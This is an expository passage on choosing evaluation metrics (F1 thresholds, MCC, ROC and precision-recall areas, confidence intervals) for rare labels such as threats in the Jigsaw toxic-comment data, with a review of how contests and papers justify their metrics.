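Lipton and colleagues showed that if the scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the maximum F1. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of flagged comments plus the number of true threats. Flagging one more comment adds 1 to the denominator. If the comment has probability s of being a threat, flagging it also adds 2s to the numerator on average, which raises F1 only if 2s is larger than the current F1. The classifier should therefore flag comments from the highest score down and stop when the scores fall to half the F1 it has reached.

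Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold is never above 0.5, and it is lower for worse detectors. A detector whose best F1 is 0.6 should flag comments scoring above 0.3, and one whose best F1 is 0.2 should flag those above 0.1.

If a classifier has learned nothing about threats and gives every comment a score of 0.0031, the prevalence of threats, its F1 for threats is highest when it flags all 223,549 comments. Flagging all of them rather than none raises F1 for threats from 0 to 0.006 and macro-F1 by 0.001.

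Lipton and colleagues saw this in a system that assigned subject terms to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853. When they set the thresholds to maximise macro-F1, the system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The threshold for "Platypus" was 0.00023, compared with 0.458 for "Humans". Nobody would use the "Platypus" classifier on its own, but averaging over thousands of labels concealed how poorly it performed.

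Maximising micro-F1 leads to the opposite mistake, flagging too few comments for rare labels. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all labels, so the same argument gives every label the same threshold, half of the best achievable micro-F1. If that F1 is 0.7, a comment needs a 35% chance of being a threat before the classifier flags it as one. A weak threat detector may never assign a probability that high, and so may flag nothing.

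A site can avoid both by basing the threshold on the harm of each error. If a missed threat is c times as bad as a false alarm, the site can flag a comment when its estimated probability of being a threat is above 1 / (1 + c), the break-even precision from the last section. The threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the maximum F1, so using it treats a missed threat as 2 / F1 − 1 times as bad as a false alarm.

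| Best F1 for threats | Threshold that maximises F1 | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.006 (useless classifier) | 0.003 | 324 |

The harm of a missed threat shouldn't depend on how good the detector is. A site that thinks a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm should use a threshold of 0.032 in all four cases, as long as the scores are calibrated. If they are not, the site can try different thresholds on labelled comments and keep the one that results in the least total harm.

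*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) also argues for setting thresholds based on an institution's tolerance for each kind of error. It reports that thresholds chosen to maximise F1 drift towards 0 or 1 as events become rarer. The maximum of 0.5 doesn't apply here because the paper's theory keeps the distribution of scores in each class fixed as events become rarer, so a score of 0.5 no longer means a 50% chance. The same would happen if a classifier calibrated on the Jigsaw data were used on ordinary comments, where threats may be much rarer.

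Nikolopoulos proposes the metric recall / (α × false positive rate + 1 − α), where a higher α means less tolerance for false alarms. It doesn't depend on prevalence, so it shares a weakness with balanced accuracy. With α = 0.5, the looser of the last section's two threat detectors scores slightly higher than the stricter one, 1.81 against 1.79, despite its roughly 10,000 extra false alarms. The stricter one scores higher once α is above about 0.55, but a site would have to know how rare threats are to see why the choice of α matters.

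Small samples also make thresholds unreliable. Lipton and colleagues describe a "winner's curse", in which the threshold that looks best on the tuning data does worse on new data. If an uninformative classifier happens to rank a comment with the label first, flagging only that comment can look better than flagging every comment. They find that this can happen in samples smaller than (1 − b) / b², where b is the label's prevalence, which is about 105,000 comments for threats. Developers should therefore choose thresholds on one set of comments and report precision and recall on another.

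### Objections to F1, and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Powers objects that F1 ignores true negatives, averages badly across classes and can reward guessing. For example, the word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always answers "noun" has 100% recall, 90% precision and an F1 of 0.95. That score is high because noun is the common class, and always guessing the rare label "threat" would give an F1 of 0.006. Powers accepts that F1 is reasonable for someone who cares about only one class, which is roughly the position of a site looking for threats. Ignoring true negatives helps here, because they make accuracy so misleading.

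The objection about trade-offs is harder to answer. Sumpter cites a proof by Hand and Christen that F1 is also a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall, with weights that depend on the classifier. The weight on precision is the number of flagged comments divided by the sum of flagged comments and true threats, and the remaining weight is on recall. The stricter threat detector flags 1,550 comments and there are 689 threats, so precision has a weight of 69%. The looser detector flags 11,798, which raises that weight to 94%. F1 therefore weights precision and recall differently for the two detectors, and the site chose neither set of weights.

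*An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, 2020) introduces F-star, a transformation of F1 meant to be easier to interpret. It equals TP / (TP + FP + FN). Among all comments that are threats or are flagged as threats, it is the share that are both. The stricter detector's F-star is 0.38. F-star is easier to explain than F1, but it always ranks classifiers in the same order, so it makes the same trade-off between precision and recall.

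Sumpter proposes adjusting the threshold until a random true threat has a 50% chance of scoring higher than a random flagged comment, and reporting the precision at that threshold. On two benchmark datasets, removing the easiest half of the negatives did not change this precision. The method sets the threshold, but a site may want a different one if a missed threat is much worse than a false alarm. In that case, the user can change the 50% to another value, such as 60%.

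The best-known alternative is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the true labels and the flags:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and random flagging scores 0 on average. Chicco and Jurman argue that all fields should prefer it to F1 and accuracy, because a high MCC requires good results on both classes. In one of their examples, 91 of 100 patients are sick, and a classifier finds 90 of them but wrongly calls all nine healthy people sick. Its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

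Threats are the opposite case, since the class of interest is rare. In Chicco and Jurman's example of this kind, a classifier finds 2 of 11 sick patients and raises one false alarm among 89 healthy people. Accuracy is 0.90, F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31, so F1 is as good a warning as MCC.

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, explains why they agree. MCC approaches √(precision × recall) as the number of true negatives grows. The table shows how close the two values already are for the two threat detectors.

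| | Stricter detector | Looser detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 40% | 5.6% |
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| √(precision × recall) | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| MCC | 0.60 | 0.22 |

For threats, MCC adds almost no information beyond precision and recall. Both MCC and F1 clearly separate the two detectors, which balanced accuracy could not do.

MCC has one advantage over F1, which Gösgens and colleagues call a constant baseline. Random flags get an MCC of 0 on average, however many there are, while their F1 depends on the number of flags. This matters for the toxic label, where flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.17, but hardly at all for threats. Averaging MCC over six labels would hide a failed label, just as macro-F1 does. Lipton and colleagues accept that a contest may need a single metric to pick a winner, but say that reporting precision and recall separately is more informative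 than reporting F1.

### How far chance can move recall

Suppose a test set has 74 threats and a classifier catches 8 of them. Its recall is 10.8%, but another 74 threats of the same kind might have given 7% or 16%. A confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small counts. With n threats and a measured recall of p, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

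where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 out of 74 it runs from about 6% to 20%. A rival that caught 12 of the same threats would have a recall of 16%, which is well inside that range, so this alone would be weak evidence that the rival is better.

| Threats in the test set | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 74 | 8 | 11% | 6% to 20% |
| 211 | 190 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

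The width of the interval depends on the number of threats, not the total number of comments. The row with 211 threats matches the contest's scored test set, and the row with five approximates a test set of 1,500 comments.

These intervals assume that the threats are independent. If one user posted several similar threats, a classifier will probably catch all of them or none, and the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also assume the labels are correct. F1 has no equally simple formula for an interval, but one can resample the test set many times and measure how much the score varies, as Sumpter did with 1,000 resamples.

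How the developer splits the data also affects how many threats end up in the test set. The Jigsaw training set has 478 threats, so a random tenth of it would contain about 48 on average, but anything from 35 to 61 would be normal. A random sample of 1,500 comments has about a one in six chance of containing two threats or fewer. A stratified split prevents this variation by dividing the threats and the other comments separately, so that a tenth of each goes into the test set.

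Stratifying is harder with multi-label data because a split that balances threats may not balance identity hate. Six labels allow 64 combinations, some of which may have only one or two comments. Iterative stratification addresses this by distributing the comments with the rarest label first, then those with the next rarest, and so on.

Stratifying fixes the number of threats in the test set, but narrowing the confidence interval for recall requires testing on more threats. Five-fold cross-validation trains five models and tests each on a different fifth of the data, so between them they are tested on all 478 threats. If the models catch 90% of these, the interval is 87% to 92%, compared with 82% to 94% for the same recall on a single fifth.

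Another option is to add extra threats to the test set. Opitz points out that recall for a class does not depend on how common the class is, so recall measured on an enriched test set still holds for ordinary comments, provided the added threats are typical ones. Precision does depend on prevalence, and on the enriched set it would be much too high. The developer can instead calculate it from recall, the false positive rate and the site's own prevalence:

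precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

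## What theory says about ROC and precision-recall curves

Precision, recall and F1 describe a classifier at one threshold. A developer who has not yet chosen a threshold can instead look at how the classifier's scores rank the comments. Good scores put most threats near the top of the list and most other comments below them. ROC curves and precision-recall curves summarise this ranking across every possible threshold. ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, and *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) traces the method to the evaluation of radar in the Second World War.

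### From a ranked list to two curves

Suppose a classifier ranks eight comments, three of which are threats. Each row of the table gives the metrics when the threshold is set to flag that row's comment and every comment ranked above it.

| Rank | Threat? | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | No | 33% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 20% | 67% |
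| 4 | No | 67% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | No | 67% | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | Yes | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 7 | No | 100% | 80% | 43% |
| 8 | No | 100% | 100% | 38% |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate. For this list, it starts at zero on both axes, goes up by a third at each threat and moves right by a fifth at each harmless comment. The area under it, ROC AUC, is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73. Counting pairs gives the same number, because the threat has the higher score in 11 of the 15 possible pairs of a threat and a harmless comment. ROC AUC is the chance that a random threat scores higher than a random harmless comment, with a tie counting as half.

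The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Average precision summarises it by weighting the precision in each row by the rise in recall since the row before:

average precision = Σ (recall in row n − recall in row n − 1) × precision in row n

Recall rises only at a threat, so average precision here is the mean of 100%, 67% and 50%, or 0.72.

A random ranking has an ROC AUC of 0.5 on average, because a threat is as likely to land above a harmless comment as below it. Its average precision is about equal to the label's prevalence, because a random set of flags contains about the same share of threats as the whole dataset. On the Jigsaw data, that is 0.096 for toxic comments and 0.0031 for threats. In very short lists, threats that land near the top by chance raise the average above prevalence. With three threats in eight comments, for example, it rises from 0.375 to about 0.53.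 On the Jigsaw data, an average precision of 0.3 is about three times the chance level for toxic comments and about a hundred times for threats.

Average precision also avoids an error that comes from drawing straight lines between points on a precision-recall curve. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, show that when the points are far apart, this usually makes the area under the curve too large. In one example, a classifier goes from 5 true and 5 false positives to 10 true and 30 false positives. If false positives rise steadily with true positives, the classifier has 15 false positives when it has 7 true positives, which is a precision of 32%. The straight line would give 40%. In a more extreme example, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, the straight line gave an area of 0.50 and the correct method gave 0.031.

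### The same ROC point on a common and a rare label

A threshold with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate gives the same point near the ideal top-left corner of an ROC plot, whichever label it belongs to. The table shows these rates applied to two labels in the full Jigsaw dataset.

| | Toxic | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments with the label | 21,384 | 689 |
| Comments without it | 202,165 | 222,860 |
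| True positives | 19,246 | 620 |
| False positives | 2,022 | 2,229 |
| Precision | 90% | 22% |

At this threshold, the classifier flags threats at 90 times the rate it flags harmless comments. But there are 323 harmless comments for every threat, so most of its flags are wrong.

A classifier with a high ROC AUC can still raise many false alarms, for the same reason. An ROC AUC of 0.99 for threats means that the average threat ranks above 99% of the harmless comments. The other 1% is about 2,200 comments, more than three times the number of threats.

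Two detectors can have nearly the same ROC AUC even if they rank threats very differently. In an invented example, detector A ranks 2,200 harmless comments first, followed by all 689 threats. Detector B ranks 620 threats first, but the other 69 come after 22,000 harmless comments.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROC AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average precision | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Comments to read to find 620 threats | 2,820 | 620 |
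| Comments to read to find all 689 | 2,889 | 22,689 |

A site with few moderators would be better off with Detector B, but a site that has to find every threat would be better off with Detector A, even though A's average precision is about a seventh of B's.

The threshold in use also has no effect on either area. If a developer divides every threat score by 1,000, the order of the comments and both areas stay the same, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier will never flag a threat. A classifier can therefore rank comments perfectly, with an ROC AUC and an average precision of 1, and still have a recall of zero. Much of the ROC curve also covers thresholds that no site would choose. Its right half begins at a false positive rate of 50%, or more than 111,000 false alarms on this dataset.

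### The case for precision-recall plots

On a fixed dataset, both curves are computed from the same four confusion-matrix counts. Davis and Goadrich use this to show that, wherever recall is above zero, each point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other. They also prove that if one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, the same is true of its precision-recall curve, and vice versa. The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can therefore rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross.

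When the curves do cross, the disagreement can be large. In Davis and Goadrich's example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier has an ROC AUC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. The other has a higher ROC AUC of 0.875 but a precision-recall area of only 0.038. The first classifier has the larger precision-recall area because it ranks over half of the positives very high, much as Detector B does.

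Davis and Goadrich also remarked that ROC curves can look too optimistic on very unbalanced data, because a large change in the number of false positives may hardly change the false positive rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) tested this with simulated scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC curves were the same for both. At one point on one curve, the classifier found 500 positives, with 160 false alarms on the balanced data and 1,600 on the unbalanced data. Only the precision-recall plot showed the resulting fall in precision, from about 75% to about 25%. Two of the simulated classifiers also had the same ROC AUC, 0.8, although one was clearly better among the top-ranked cases.

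Saito and Rehmsmeier re-tested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes. One test set had 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates. RNAmicro had the best ROC AUC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of 0.054. MiRFinder had the best precision-recall area, only 0.106, despite a lower ROC AUC of 0.772. Someone who saw only the ROC results might not have realised that nearly all the candidates RNAmicro identified as genes would be false.

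### The case for ROC curves

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) interpret the same simulation differently in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They argue that the ROC curve stays the same because the mix of cases has changed but the classifier's quality has not. ROC AUC depends only on how scores are distributed within the positives and within the negatives, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) also derives. When Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers on data with 1%, 10% and 50% positives, each one's typical ROC AUC stayed constant while the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically.

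This only works if the extra negatives resemble the ones already there. Suppose the list of eight comments gains 95 harmless ones. They could resemble the existing five harmless comments, with 19 more at each of their scores, or they could be easy ones that all score below the original eight.

| | Original list | 95 similar comments added | 95 easy comments added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROC AUC | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
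| Average precision | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Richardson and colleagues found both patterns when they added negatives to real data on antibodies. On a toxicity dataset, adding easy negatives such as thank-you notes and questions about formatting would raise the ROC AUC for threats, even though the classifier was no better at telling a threat from an angry insult. Adding more angry insults would lower average precision without the classifier getting any worse. Neither metric is safe for comparing results on the Jigsaw data with results from another site unless the negatives in both are about equally hard to classify.

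Some researchers divide the precision-recall area by the prevalence to make results comparable. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) does this when studying how to detect errors in language models' calls to software tools. Richardson and colleagues tried this correction and two others, and none removed the effect of imbalance. On the short list, average precision divided by prevalence rises from 1.9 to 13 after adding the 95 similar comments, although the classifier separates threats from harmless comments exactly as well as before.

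### Which ranking mistakes count most

Richardson's group and Saito and Rehmsmeier disagree mainly about whether a metric should change with prevalence. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that for choosing between models, prevalence is beside the point. What matters is which ranking mistakes each area rewards a developer for fixing. Their Theorem 1 writes the two areas in nearly the same form:

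ROC AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × E[FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

E is an average over thresholds t, one at the score of each true threat. At threshold t, FPR(t) is the false positive rate and flagged(t) is the share of all comments flagged. On the eight-comment list, the false positive rates at the three threats are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.27, so ROC AUC is 0.73. The shares flagged are 1/8, 3/8 and 6/8. Dividing each rate by its share gives 0, 0.53 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.44, so the precision-recall area is 1 − 5/8 × 0.44 = 0.72.

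The only model-dependent difference is the division by flagged(t). This share is tiny near the top of the list, so false alarms there greatly lower the precision-recall area.

Theorem 2 applies this to the smallest possible mistake, a harmless comment directly above a threat. Let f′ᵢ be the model after swapping the two comments in mistake i. If mistake j is higher up the list than mistake i, the theorem states that

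ROC AUC(f′ᵢ) = ROC AUC(f′ⱼ)

precision-recall area(f′ᵢ) < precision-recall area(f′ⱼ)

The short list has one such mistake at ranks 2 and 3 and another at ranks 5 and 6. Fixing either one raises ROC AUC from 0.73 to 0.80 because, as Beam noted, each such swap adds 1 divided by the number of pairs, which is 1/15 here. Fixing the upper mistake raises average precision from 0.72 to 0.83, while fixing the lower one raises it only to 0.76.

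Correcting a mistake near the top of the list usually raises the precision-recall area more than correcting one lower down. Moving the k-th threat from rank r to rank r − 1, past a harmless comment, raises average precision by k / (r(r − 1)) divided by the number of threats. This gain normally shrinks as r grows, but a larger k can outweigh that. In a list with ten harmless comments, then nine threats, one harmless comment and a last threat, moving the last threat up one rank raises average precision by 0.0024, while moving the first threat up one rank raises it by only 0.0009.

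Theorem 3 is about fairness between groups. Suppose the comments come from two forums, and the scores are calibrated for forum 0. Consider the single mistake whose correction would raise the precision-recall area most. The theorem states that

P(both comments in that mistake come from forum 1) → 1 as P(threat | forum 0) → 0

Calibrated scores on a forum with hardly any threats are nearly all low, so its comments seldom reach the top of the list, where corrections are worth most. A developer who tunes a model on this area may improve it for forum 1 and neglect forum 0. The proof assumes the highest-scoring mistake is the most valuable to correct, so the exceptions to Theorem 2 make it incomplete.

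McDermott and colleagues tested the effect on simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. At each step, they made the small change that most improved either ROC AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve. Choosing by ROC AUC improved both groups about equally, while choosing by the precision-recall area favoured the 5% group. In a more realistic version, which picked the best of 15 random reshufflings at each step, choosing by the precision-recall area even lowered the 1% group's ROC AUC. However, that version had only 100 cases per group, so the 1% group contained about one positive.

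Their evidence from real data is weaker. They trained models on four public datasets, compared groups by sex and by race, and checked whether a high area under the precision-recall curve coincided with better results for the higher-prevalence group. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The effect grew with the difference in prevalence, but the rank correlation of 0.905 comes from only eight combinations of dataset and attribute.

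They recommend ROC AUC when nobody knows yet how serious each kind of error is, when misses are especially serious, or when several groups should benefit equally. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are the more serious error and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing which molecules to test in an expensive laboratory trial. They don't object to reporting both.

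McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better metric for unbalanced data, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only work that does not make it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the curve for such data but did not claim that the area under it is the better metric.

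### The debate since 2024

The older advice is still common. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that ROC AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* (2026), on classifying rare cases, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for preferring the area under the precision-recall curve. Both are right that a small false positive rate can hide many false alarms. That is a good reason to report precision, but it doesn't establish that a site should use the model with the larger precision-recall area.

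*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, the work on early oesophageal cancer, accepts McDermott's argument that neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve is always preferable, but adds that neither alone shows the workload that false positives create. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that ROC AUC favours neither class but does not reflect the number of errors.

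The choice of curve often matters in practice. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods for predicting missing connections in networks. On test sets with ten negatives for every positive, the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves ranked the methods considerably differently for a significant number of datasets.

Beam raises the separate question of how well the area under each curve can tell two similar models apart given the noise in a finite test set. In simulations, ROC AUC was generally better at this, but the precision-recall area was better for choosing among strong classifiers of a rare outcome. A team fine-tuning a good threat detector may well face that choice. These results concern statistical noise, so they don't settle which mistakes the team should fix first.

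### Threats with low scores

McDermott's advice gives reasons to use either metric for threats. Missing a threat is harmful, which favours ROC AUC, but moderators can read only so many comments, so the highest-scored comments matter more, which favours the precision-recall curve.

A classifier that relies heavily on swearing may give a low score to a threat that contains no offensive words, placing it far down the ranking, where average precision hardly rewards improvements. On the Jigsaw data, moving the highest-ranked threat up past the 100 harmless comments above it raises average precision by 0.0014. Moving the 600th threat from behind 10,000 harmless comments to behind 9,900 raises it by less than 0.000001. A developer who picks models by average precision could therefore end up with one that ranks obvious threats slightly better but is no better at finding disguised ones.

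ROC AUC rises equally in both cases. It also rises when a threat moves up the ranking but stays too low for any moderator to read. Moving a threat from behind 150,000 harmless comments to behind 100,000 raises ROC AUC five times as much as moving one from behind 10,000 to the top.

### Averaging areas over labels

The Jigsaw contest ranked its entries by the mean of six ROC AUCs, one per label. A mean of 0.98 could come from six labels at 0.98, or from five at 0.99 and threat at 0.93. With threat at 0.93, an average of about 15,600 harmless comments rank above each threat. If the other five labels were at 0.99, a random ranking for threat would still give a mean of 0.91.

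Averaging the six labels' average precisions makes a failure on one label more visible than averaging their ROC AUCs, because ranking threats at random gives an average precision close to 0 instead of a ROC AUC of 0.5. If the other five labels had average precisions of 0.8, a random ranking for threats would lower the mean from 0.8 to 0.67. As with macro-F1, though, six mediocre rankings could have the same mean.

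*Classification performance assessment for imbalanced multiclass data* points out that pooling all the labels into one ROC curve has the same drawback as micro-F1, because the largest classes count most. Pooling also compares scores across labels, so the result can change if one label's scores are generally lower than another's. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) reports a simulation in which each class had its own score scale, and the weighted average of the per-class ROC AUCs exceeded the pooled ROC AUC by 0.072 on average.

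### Measures tied to a decision

A site that knows how many false alarms it can handle can set that as a limit and measure recall within it. Recall at fixed precision is the highest recall a classifier reaches with precision at or above a chosen level, such as 50%. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) also maximises recall while capping the share of flags that are wrong. It rejects ROC AUC because a low false positive rate can still leave a large share of flags wrong. It rejects the area under the precision-recall curve because that metric fixes recall first and only then reduces the wrong flags.

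Recall at a fixed false positive rate limits false alarms as a share of harmless comments instead. The limit has to be much stricter for rare labels. To reach a given precision at a given recall, the false positive rate can be at most

prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For a recall of 90% and a precision of 50%, this is 9.5% for toxic but only 0.28% for threats.

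If missing threats is the main concern, the site can hold recall at a set level and measure the false positive rate there. *CoT-Kinetics* (2025), which scores the reasoning of language models, reports the false positive rate at 95% recall. For threats in the Jigsaw data, each percentage point of that rate adds about 2,229 false alarms.

Partial area under the ROC curve is a compromise for sites that can't commit to one threshold. It covers false positive rates from zero up to a chosen maximum, and is usually rescaled so that a random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Richardson and colleagues recommend it when the top of the ranking matters most, and use a maximum of 10%. A 10% limit would be far too loose for threats, because it allows about 22,000 false alarms, or 32 for every threat in the data. The two detectors with the same ROC AUC show how much the limit matters.

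| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall at a precision of at least 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 0% | 90% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Partial area up to 10%, rescaled | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Partial area up to 0.1%, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A site can also set the limit as the number of comments its moderators can read. If they can read 1,000 of these comments, Detector A finds no threats and Detector B finds 620. If they can read 3,000, Detector A finds all 689 and Detector B still finds 620. *Partial VOROS* (2025) proposes a metric that combines the costs of errors with limits on precision and capacity.

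The site should set the limit before seeing the results, since a different limit can change which detector performs best. It should also base the limit on its own comments, because precision depends on prevalence.

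## What competitions and papers choose to report

More than 4,500 teams entered the Jigsaw contest, and they tuned their models to the metric that decided the ranking. That metric was mean log loss when the contest opened in December 2017, and it changed to mean ROC AUC on January 30, 2018. Neither metric needs a threshold, so no team had to decide which comments to flag.

### Log loss

Log loss treats each score as a probability and measures how far it is from the true answer. For one label and N comments,

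log loss = −(1 / N) × Σ [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is a comment's score and y is 1 if the comment truly carries the label and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A threat that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that scores 0.01 adds 4.6. The contest computed this for each label and averaged the six results. A user in *How to convert multi-label predictions into multi-class probabilities?*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, warned other entrants not to turn their scores into yes-or-no answers, because confident mistakes cost the most.

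If the always-no baseline gives every comment a score of 0, a single threat makes its log loss infinite. But a model can avoid this without reading any comments, by giving every comment a score equal to the label's prevalence. The table shows the log loss this produces on the full Jigsaw dataset, and how much the mean would fall if the model then predicted one label perfectly.

| Label | Log loss when every score is the prevalence | Fall in the mean if the label becomes perfect |
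| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 0.315 | 0.053 |
| Obscene | 0.211 | 0.035 |
| Insult | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| Identity hate | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Severe toxic | 0.050 | 0.008 |
| Threat | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Mean | 0.142 | |

If a model predicts the threat base rate for every comment, its log loss is 5.8 on each of the 689 threats but only 0.003 on each of the other 222,860 comments, so the average loss for the threat label is tiny. Detecting threats perfectly instead lowers the mean loss across labels from 0.142 to 0.138. The same improvement on the toxic label lowers it from 0.142 to 0.089, so a team with limited time had little reason to work on threats.

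### Why the contest changed its metric

The organisers' notice attributed the switch to changes in the dataset. *Kaggle* (2018), a retrospective by a contestant whose team finished in the top 1%, gives more detail. Part of the data was already public, so Jigsaw had to collect and label a new test set, whose comments had a slightly different distribution from the training comments. Teams were also improving their log loss by adjusting their scores after training, which the retrospective calls "silly post-processing".

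Suppose 10% of the training comments are toxic but only 5% of the test comments are. A model that gives every comment a score of 0.10 has a log loss of 0.215 on the test set. Halving its scores lowers this to 0.199, although the model still gives every comment the same score. This lowers the mean log loss over six labels by 0.0028, while a perfect threat detector would lower it by 0.0035.

ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. The switch to ROC AUC also gave threats much more weight. Going from a random ranking to a perfect one on any label, whether threats or toxic comments, raises the mean ROC AUC by 0.083. Nothing in the notice or the retrospective suggests the organisers intended this, but it made the contest fairer to rare labels.

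The drawback of the change was that, after January 30, a team gained nothing by making its scores usable as probabilities. Log loss rewards such calibrated scores, and a site needs them if it wants to work out a threshold from the harm of each error.

The winning team's mean ROC AUC was 0.9885, only 0.0064 higher than the baseline's 0.9821. The baseline, trained by the retrospective's team, was a simple linear model based on word counts. If that difference came entirely from the threat label, the two models' scores on that label would differ by 0.038. The retrospective gives only the mean score for each of the eight models it lists, so a reader can't tell which label the better models improved on.

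Chance probably affected the order of the top teams. The contestant's team missed a gold medal by 0.0002. The scored test set has only 211 threats, so moving one threat from the bottom of the model's ranking to the top changes the mean by about 0.0008. Moving it past a quarter of the harmless comments would have closed the gap.

At least one paper, *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection*, wrongly describes the contest's metric as the average area under six precision-recall curves, when it was the mean ROC AUC. The paper reports a contest score of 0.5782 for a model trained on only 41 comments per class. That would be a very good precision-recall area for so little training, since a random ranking has a mean average precision of about 0.04 on this data. But a random ranking has a mean ROC AUC of 0.5, so the model did only slightly better than random.

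The same paper does note that calling every comment benign would be right 90% of the time, so it rebalances the data into seven classes of equal size. Missing every threat then lowers a classifier's accuracy by 14 percentage points. But accuracy on balanced classes equals mean recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the classifier would raise among ordinary comments, where threats are rare.

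### The reasons authors give for their metrics

Opitz studied how organisers of SemEval, a yearly event in which teams compete on language-processing tasks, justify their choice of metric. The sample was 42 overview papers on classification tasks from the previous five years. Opitz recorded whether each paper gave a formula for its metric and what kind of argument it made for using it.

| What the overview paper contains | Share of the 42 papers |
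| --- | --- |
| A formula for the metric | 23.8% |
| A sensible argument for the metric | 10.9% |
| A weak argument | 14.3% |
| No argument, or a stock phrase such as "As is standard" | 73.8% |

The 10.9% is probably a misprint for 11.9%, which is five papers out of 42. No whole number of papers out of 42 gives 10.9%, and with 11.9% the three shares for arguments add up to 100%.

A typical weak argument for using macro-F1, the most common metric in the sample, is that the labels are imbalanced. The argument is weak because it leaves out what macro-F1 does about the imbalance and why that suits the task. As the section on F1 showed, two formulas share the name macro-F1, and readers sometimes can't tell which one a paper means if it doesn't give the formula.

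Opitz also re-ranked the entries in a 2017 contest in which 37 systems classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked them by macro-averaged recall, and two systems tied for first place with 68.1%. Both found only about 51% of the tweets in one of the three classes. The system in fifth place found between 64% and 70% of every class and had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Someone who didn't want any class neglected might well have preferred it.

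The ranking may have affected which papers people read. When Opitz checked, the two winning papers had 555 and 271 citations, while none of the next six had more than 30. Opitz calls citation counts a very coarse measure of popularity, and the winners may have been cited more for other reasons.

The survey relies on judgment about whether an argument is sensible, and Opitz is the paper's only author, although the annotations are public. Organisers may also have had good reasons that they didn't write down. Still, three quarters of the papers gave no argument at all, and that figure depends less on judgment. The literature search by McDermott and colleagues, described in the last section, similarly found that many authors who prefer precision-recall areas cited nothing to support that preference.

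### The CoGate-LSTM preprint

Some papers include enough detail for a reader to recalculate their metrics. *CoGate-LSTM* (Mohammad, 2025), a preprint from October 2025, presents a small neural network for toxicity classification. Newer models are stronger, so the paper is relevant here for how it reports its results. The abstract reports an accuracy of 96.0% and a macro-F1 of 0.881, compared with 0.812 for BERT, a widely used language model. It also reports large gains on the threat, severe toxic and identity hate labels.

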